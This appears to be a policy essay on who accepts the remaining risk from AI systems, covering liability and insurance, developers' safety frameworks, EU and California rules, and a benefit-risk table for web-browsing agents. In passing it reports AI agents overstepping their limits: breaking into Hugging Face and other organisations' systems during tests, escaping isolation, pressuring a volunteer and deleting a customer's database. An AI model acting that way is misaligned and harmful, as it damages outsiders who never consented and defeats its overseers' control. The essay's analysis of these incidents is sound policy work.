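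Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its public share offering, filed in October 2026, that after a catastrophic AI incident any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might not have enough capacity or expertise to cover the loss. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the passage, in which Anthropic also warns that it may be unable to get some kinds of AI cover. The statement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because companies list remote dangers in these documents to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. It also doesn't give the size or probability of such a loss.

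*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's funds at $131 billion. American officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so at that rate the whole sum would cover compensation for about 10,000 deaths. Anthropic has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power.

A company that can't pay for a disaster also has too little reason to prevent one. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the firm ten times its own expected loss.

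Compulsory insurance would help cover medium-sized losses, and insurers might insist on better safeguards before selling a policy. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, up to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount, and Congress would have to decide who pays the rest. A similar scheme for AI could guarantee outsiders some money, but a cap would leave them with the largest risks.

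### Whether payment turns a right into a price

Legal scholars distinguish rules that forbid taking something without the owner's consent from rules that allow it if the taker pays. The objection to relying on compensation is that it moves outsiders from the first kind of rule to the second. Suppose a developer expects its agents to damage 200 businesses a year and sets aside $10 million to pay them. A hotel owner who would never have let an agent in has to accept whatever sum a court thinks reasonable, and the developer has in effect bought the right to break in. Sam Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and a company with enough money might treat those things as a business expense.

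The reply is that paying for damage doesn't make it permissible to cause it. Courts can order a company to stop, prosecutors can bring charges, and juries can award extra damages as punishment. In 1981 a California court upheld $3.5 million in such damages against Ford, after a boy was severely burned in one of its cars. The jury had heard evidence that Ford knew of cheap ways to make the fuel system safer and had put them off to save money. The award was meant to stop companies from choosing to pay for injuries instead of preventing them. Also, without compensation, the hotel owner would have lost $50,000 as well as her right to refuse.

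The reply succeeds when the developer has taken reasonable precautions and pays for the accidents that remain. It is much less persuasive when the same kind of break-in happens every year and the developer could prevent it by giving its agents less access. In that case the payments do work like a price, and a court should order the developer to stop.

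## Who accepts the remaining risk of AI systems today

Before a drug or an AI model is released, someone decides whether the risk that remains after all the safeguards is small enough to accept. The FDA decides this for drugs sold in the United States. For the most capable AI models, the developer usually decides, under rules it wrote itself. Courts usually deal with any harm afterward.

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, as they promised to do at a summit in Seoul in 2024. These frameworks describe the dangers a company tests for, the safeguards it will use and who decides whether to go ahead.

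### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. For more than two years, the policy set safeguards for each dangerous ability, which the company had to have ready before it released a model with that ability. If they weren't ready, an earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to reduce the risk promptly "to acceptable levels" in the meantime. The company also promised to stop training more capable models if its protections fell short.

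In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

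It makes some strategic sense for a company to pause only when it has a lead, because it can then stop for a while without letting a less careful rival overtake it. This makes less sense to the people at risk, because a harm such as an agent erasing a hotel's records is just as bad for the hotel if the agent's developer was in second place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a table listing what the whole industry should do beside what Anthropic plans to do itself. One row concerns AI that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon. The industry-wide recommendation is that every developer make a strong argument that such a team couldn't misuse or steal the model. For its own part, Anthropic promises advice for policymakers and protections at least as strong as those it already uses against less skilled people,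 applied to more kinds of request. It hopes to bring about the industry-wide measures but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so it promises less than it thinks safety requires.

The company says it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs for the world at large. It publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks of training or releasing its models. This is a benefit-risk assessment, but the company doing it also sells the product. Because the aim concerns total benefits and costs, a model could meet it even if users got all the benefits and outsiders suffered all the harm.

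Anthropic wants outside experts to review these reports. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. That makes it harder for managers to pick sympathetic reviewers. The reviewers assess the company's reasoning, but Anthropic still decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

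### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI is unusually direct about who accepts the remaining risk: "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks" (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without its recommendation. A committee of the board can ask for information, and the board can reverse a decision. Everyone with a formal role therefore works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The public learns about major releases from the test results and reasoning that the company publishes.

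The April 2025 version of the framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level if it lacks adequate safeguards. That version covers only dangers of "severe harm", which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

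Anthropic's policy also concerns only the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence. Neither document is designed to decide whether ordinary harm to outsiders is acceptable. If 10,000 agents each cost outsiders $10 million a year, like the imaginary agent, the total damage would be $100 billion a year, which is still below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health website did far less damage than that. Anthropic deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society, but these don't determine how many break-ins to tolerate.

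### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, covers ordinary harms, but only in certain uses. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. Under Article 9(5), the provider must make sure that the residual risk from each hazard and from the system overall "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and risks to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

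The article doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own compliance, so in practice it usually makes the first judgement. A national authority can challenge that judgement later, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority. These protections help a rejected job applicant, but they don't give her a say before the system is used on her.

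The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Then it must control the risks it can't remove, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. This order matters to third parties because they can't act on a warning in instructions they never see.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. An agent that books hotels probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

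General-purpose models come under separate rules, and their developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code deals with large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A company that signs has to set its own risk acceptance criteria in advance, decide whether each model meets them and explain that decision to the EU's AI Office. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it.

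The criteria must include a safety margin. Suppose a company decides that it mustn't release a model able to break into a well-defended bank unaided. It has to act before a test shows that a model can do this, because the test may underestimate the model, better tools may make the model more capable, or users may get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' own frameworks often leave out such a margin.

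The code lets a company express its estimates in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers, such as a percentage range multiplied by a sum in euros. This is understandable when nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe, but it makes companies hard to compare, since one may call a risk "moderate" that another calls "critical". The FAA avoids this problem in aviation by setting the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every manufacturer.

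Elected representatives passed the AI Act, so Europeans have collectively authorised a procedure for accepting risk, but the Act doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. That amount is to be settled later, and AI companies make the first proposal.

### California's law and the White House accord

California requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to do something risks a fine, while one that writes that it "may" do it probably doesn't. The law could therefore reward vague promises unless officials insist on precise ones.

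xAI had already moved in that direction before the law passed. A draft from February 2025 committed the company to letting outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version it replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and no commitment to outside testing of safeguards remained.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

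The accord addresses a weakness in companies' frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied did not mention internal audits in their frameworks, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Auditors check whether a company has followed its rules, but somebody still has to decide how much risk those rules should allow. An elected president's signature gives the accord some democratic backing, at least in the United States, but it isn't a vote on the risk and can't authorise anything on behalf of Australians.

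### Whether anyone asked the public

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, tested whether developers had consulted anyone outside the industry about how much risk to tolerate. They scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria formed four equally weighted groups, on how companies identify, evaluate, reduce and govern risk. A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, 10 per cent if it barely did, and up to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company might act. Two other researchers checked the initial scores for consistency.

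Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best commitment on each point from the other eleven would have scored 54 per cent. Most companies could therefore raise their standards by adopting commitments that others have already made, although a company with less advanced models may find it easy to promise safeguards that it will never need.

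One criterion was whether the company had consulted the public, or sought guidance from regulators where any existed, on how much risk was tolerable. Eleven companies scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for mentioning its use of high-quality research and information from industry forums. That was generous, since neither source is the public or a regulator.

The criterion hardly affects the totals. It counts for half of a subgroup that makes up 20 per cent of a larger group, which in turn makes up 35 per cent of one of the four main groups. Its share of the overall score is:

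0.5 × 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.9 per cent

A company could therefore rank first without asking anybody, as Anthropic did. This weighting is reasonable for judging how well a company controls danger, but someone who cares mainly about whether it has the right to impose the danger would weight the question far more heavily.

No company stated the largest probability of harm it would accept. xAI's framework sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI's defines severe harm. But neither specifies whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an event or only a 1 in a million chance. American launch operators, by contrast, follow published limits on the probability of harm.

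The researchers scored only the companies' frameworks, so they would have missed any consultation that a framework didn't mention. They also had to use their own judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates the rewrite. These limits do not make it likely that eleven companies held public consultations without mentioning them.

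### When a developer is entitled to accept a risk

Van Lier and colleagues reject the kind of argument a company might make that the public has accepted AI by using it. They cite the philosopher Behnam Taebi, who distinguishes a risk that people accept from one that is ethically acceptable. A market or a majority may accept a technology because the people it harms know too little about it or have no realistic alternative.

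They propose three conditions for accepting the residual risk of an autonomous robot. The limits on the harm it can do must be credible, given how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage can be undone. The decision must be publicly justified, with attention to who bears the risk and who may accept it. The decision must also remain open to revision because conditions can change. For example, playground equipment that was safe when installed can burn children in the hotter summers that climate change brings.

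AI developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's went through five versions between February and July 2026. But a revision can loosen a rule, whereas the paper's condition is to reassess the risk and stop if necessary. Developers do worst on justification. A website owner harmed by an AI agent bore the risk without having the power to accept it, and may struggle to get redress.

Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in stages, as a social experiment that can be stopped. They would evaluate what a robot has learned in public settings before allowing it into private ones. This order is odd if consent matters, because a robot tested in public first would meet strangers who hadn't volunteered, whereas drug trials start with volunteers and reach the wider public last.

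Ziosi and colleagues treat setting acceptance criteria as an unsolved problem. Tests of a model's abilities leave out much of what determines whether anyone gets hurt, such as who is trying to misuse it. There is also no agreed way to add up different risks. If a model's risk of helping a terrorist is acceptable but its risk of deceiving voters is too high, it isn't clear whether the company should reject the whole model. The review lists affected members of the public among those who should help set the criteria, along with developers, standards bodies and researchers. Some of the work it cites proposes panels that bring these groups together.

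### Releasing a model only to vetted users

Developers can also limit who gets a model. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company judged the model too dangerous for public release and gave it to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so they could find and fix the flaws.

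Restricting the release of Mythos was a sensible precaution. Criminals can't misuse a model without access to it, and when Apple fixes a flaw, the repair protects millions of people who have never heard of Mythos. Outsiders probably gained more than they would have from a public release.

The FDA similarly kept the opioid Dsuvia out of patients' homes, but it had consulted its advisers first and didn't stand to profit from the drug. Anthropic itself assessed the danger, designed the restriction and chose who would get the model. A hospital left off the list had no formal way to argue that it needed protection as urgently as a bank did.

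Restricted access can also fail. Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, wrote in Persuasion (2026) that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos within weeks. Restricting access also controls only who uses a model, so a list of approved customers wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

### The case for deciding alone

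Anthropic doesn't promise more mainly because the total danger depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused to install better safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic accepts that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that fixed limits could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors accept weaker safeguards.

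A calculation helps to show when this argument works. Suppose five companies each run a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9 per cent

If one company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 3.9 per cent. But suppose its research and example had been making the other four safer, and their risk rises to 1.5 per cent each without it. The total is then 1 − 0.985^4, or about 5.9 per cent, which is higher than if the company had continued. The total would be the same either way if the others' risk rose to about 1.25 per cent each. So the careful company makes the world safer by continuing only if its departure would raise its rivals' risk by more than a quarter. That could be true, but it is a large effect, and the company claiming it has an interest in believing it.

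Some companies apply similar reasoning to individual models. Before the rewrite, Anthropic's framework already allowed it to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind and Meta also compare their models with what is already available. This can be a good argument for misuse, because a scammer who can't use one voice generator will use another, but it is a bad argument for accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and no rival's agents would have done so if OpenAI hadn't run the test.

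Another reason American developers decide alone is that they have no equivalent of the FDA to ask for approval. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. It would like countries to harmonise their standards so that they don't compete to have the weakest.

Guirado rejects the idea that a company should decide in the meantime. She complains that no independent body evaluated Mythos and that Anthropic told policymakers and the public only after it had settled its plan. She thinks the people running AI companies are responding to incentives that reward progress now and leave the consequences for later, rather than acting out of malice, and that they all reason, "If I don't build it, someone else will." She wants independent testing before release, standard public reports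 on risk, protection for whistleblowers, and liability for foreseeable harm.

Guirado and Anthropic agree on more than her tone suggests. Both want outsiders to judge whether an AI system is safe enough, but they disagree about what a company may do until there is a way for outsiders to do this. The developers' argument is weaker here than it looks, because it is only about pausing. It explains why a company might not stop while its rivals continue, but not why it can't ask a panel of ordinary people what risk they would tolerate, publish a probability, or report every known break-in by its agents to the victim within days. These steps would burden a company much less than a pause, and some, such as prompt notification, would give its rivals almost no advantage.

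The public's limited knowledge is no excuse either, because experts can estimate a risk without deciding whether strangers must bear it.

### A benefit-risk table for an agent that uses the web

Under its draft guidance on opioids, the FDA would consider patients and "nonpatients" separately, which suggests a better way to make these decisions. The table below applies this approach to an AI agent that browses websites, fills in forms and makes bookings. Each cell begins with a rating of the evidence available in 2026.

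| | Benefits | Kinds of harm | How often harm happens | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Some evidence. People pay for agents, but that doesn't measure how much they gain. | Some evidence. Users have reported losing data and money. | No reliable figure. | Some evidence. Users can set spending limits and approve important steps. |
| Third parties | No reliable evidence. Gains such as cheaper services are plausible. | Good evidence. Agents have entered several organisations' systems and put pressure on a software volunteer. | Evidence from tests only. One set of tests found unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of runs. | Weak evidence. Isolation has failed in several developers' tests. |

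A regulator of AI agents would ask what users could do without one, much as the FDA considers how serious a disease is. An agent saves ten minutes for someone who can easily book a hotel, but it may give a good deal of independence to a blind person who struggles with badly designed websites. A regulator could reasonably tolerate more risk to users in the second case, just as the FDA tolerates more from a drug for a severe disease, but that wouldn't mean the hotel should tolerate more risk too.

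The evidence on harm to users consists mostly of individual reports. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. Such cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Developers probably still learn about many of the mistakes that affect users, because users have a reason to complain to the company.

The third-party row contains both the table's strongest evidence, which is about the kinds of harm, and its weakest, which is about benefits. Most of the well-documented break-ins come from developers' own tests, so they show what a capable agent can do to outsiders but not what a commercial booking agent normally does. Nobody knows whether the owners of small websites gain anything from other people's agents or mostly pay for the extra traffic and security.

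Opioid regulators use evidence beyond trials, and a regulator of AI agents could similarly ask web hosting companies and national cybersecurity agencies to report incidents. Reporting would be much easier if agents had to identify themselves to the sites they visit. Developers hold the most useful records. OpenAI has already searched billions of past runs for misbehaviour. If it published how many of those runs interacted with an outsider's system, and how many did so without permission, regulators would have much better evidence for the third-party entry in the frequency column.

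While the table has gaps, a regulator could let an agent read public pages and make bookings through channels that hotels have opened to it, but withhold broader access until its developer could show how often outsiders get hurt. This would be more practical than adding the rows together, which would count the users' benefits in full and the unmeasured harm to outsiders as zero, so that almost any popular agent would pass. It would also be more practical than refusing every agent until the table was complete, which would prevent anyone from collecting the figures on ordinary use.
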